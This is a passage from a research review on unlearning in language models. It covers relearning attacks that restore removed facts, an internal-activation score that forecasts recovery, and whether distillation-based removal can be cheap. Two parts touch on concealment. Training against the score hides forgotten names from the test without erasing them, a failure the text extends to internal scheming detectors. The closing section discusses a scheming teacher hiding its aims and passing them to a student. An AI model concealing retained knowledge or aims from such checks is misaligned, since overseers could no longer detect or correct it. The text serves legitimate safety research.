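Differences in dataset size can also distort comparisons of which text best reverses unlearning. *BLUR* reported that text closer in subject to the removed material was more effective, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that the sets of text differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every model the same number of steps and compared peak recovery, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

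Sentence structure affected recovery more than subject matter did. After a model had unlearned the full names of some invented authors, training it on similarly worded questions about other authors restored the names better than training it on other facts about the same people. A relearning test that uses only text on the same subject could therefore make unlearning look more permanent than it is. Rewording the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning reduced this recovery.

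### Forecasting recovery

Relearning tests take time, and a faster test would examine the model's internal activity without retraining it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced such a test and applied it to 398 published models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors.

Their test asks questions that point to a forgotten author without naming the person. Considering only questions to which a model's answer doesn't reveal the author, it translates activity in the middle and later layers into words and checks whether part of the author's name is among the ten most strongly supported. If A is the share of questions for which this happens, the score is

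(A_unlearned − A_clean) / (A_original − A_clean)

The clean model never learned about these authors. A score of 0 means the unlearned model has the same A as the clean model, and a score of 1 means it has the same A as the original. If A is 60% for the original model, 10% for the clean one and 45% for the unlearned one, the score is 35/50 = 0.7.

The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models showed more of the missing names internally than the clean model did. To test whether the score predicted recovery, Song and colleagues retrained a sample of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They retrained the clean model the same way as a control. Models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70) and to regain more facts beyond what the control learned (+0.35).

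The second correlation was only +0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful. The scores also could not predict which facts would return. The main version of the test scored 0.504, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway shared by many facts, so reopening it for some facts restores others too. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that retraining on some unlearned facts restored the rest.

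They then trained models to lower the score directly. The strongest version reduced it from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after relearning rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. A separate measure of the information remaining in the model's internal activity hardly changed. The training apparently made the names harder for the test to detect without removing them.

Developers who used the test to guide training could therefore make it useless as a warning. The same could happen to internal tests for scheming. None of the eight unlearning methods used to make these 398 models resets weights, so the study doesn't show whether damage followed by distillation would lower the score for the right reason.

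### Whether robust removal can be cheap

In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee argues that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible. He writes that networks don't store abilities in separate parts, so removing one ability requires rebuilding much of the structure it shares with others. He thinks enough damage is necessary for robust removal but doesn't guarantee it, and he expects the amount required to depend on the model and the ability.

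A critic on the Alignment Forum found Lee and colleagues' UNDO results underwhelming because reaching half the robustness of filtered training took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. The researchers replied that their relearning tests were very demanding, since even the oracle, which had never seen multiplication or division problems before the test, reached about 50% accuracy on them. They also expect AI companies to have faster ways of distilling models. They added that some companies already distill their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little to the cost.

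Several people in the discussion proposed concentrating the noise on the weights that contribute most to the unwanted ability. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this idea, arguing that the distance between the original and unlearned weights is a poor guide to robustness. A large change may fall mostly on weights that the wanted abilities need, and retraining then tends strongly to reverse it. A smaller change can last longer if it falls on weights that matter mainly to the unwanted ability. UNDO shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so it probably does much of its damage to useful functions, and much of the repair training probably goes to restoring them.

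Another proposal was to alternate light damage and repair. Four rounds at α = 0.2 would leave 0.8⁴ = 41% of each weight if repair rebuilt nothing, about as much as one round at α = 0.6. But repair rebuilds useful functions between rounds, so the model would be less damaged at any moment and might be easier to restore. The selection argument for repeated forgetting and relearning implies that an unwanted ability the teacher doesn't show should get weaker in each round. The researchers reported no experiment on this proposal.

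Some methods from 2026 make relearning harder without a reset, which may be evidence against Lee's pessimism. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step to existing unlearning methods that targets less prominent components of a model's internal representations. This step lowered accuracy on the removed material after relearning and left MMLU scores about the same or better.

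*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion weights on the biology part of WMDP. After ordinary unlearning, its accuracy was 26%, and relearning raised this to 51%, or to 63% in a stronger test. With the paper's added protection, accuracy in the stronger test was 36%. That is a large improvement, but resistance to one relearning test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. A better test of Lee's claim would compare these models with one trained on filtered data, with relearning as long as in the UNDO experiments.

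### Distilling a model with hidden aims

Lee also suggests that distillation might help against deceptive alignment (scheming), because a new student would learn from the teacher's good behavior but might not pick up its hidden aims. He cites research on subliminal learning that found a teacher can pass traits to a student through seemingly unrelated outputs, but only if both started from the same weights. He calls his account speculative, and the experiments on Korean and arithmetic did not test it.

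If he is right about the starting weights, a partial reset is riskier than training a new student from scratch. At α = 0.6, the damaged copy keeps 40% of each of the teacher's weights, so training it to imitate the teacher might restore the hidden aims along with the useful abilities. Heavier damage should reduce this risk, but in Gemma-2-2B even α = 0.35 did more harm than the available training could repair.

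The suppression step would also be difficult because it requires examples of the unwanted behavior, and a developer who suspects scheming may have none. A scheming teacher might already hide its aims on ordinary text, making suppression unnecessary there. But if the imitation data included a situation in which the teacher acted on those aims, the student would learn to do the same.
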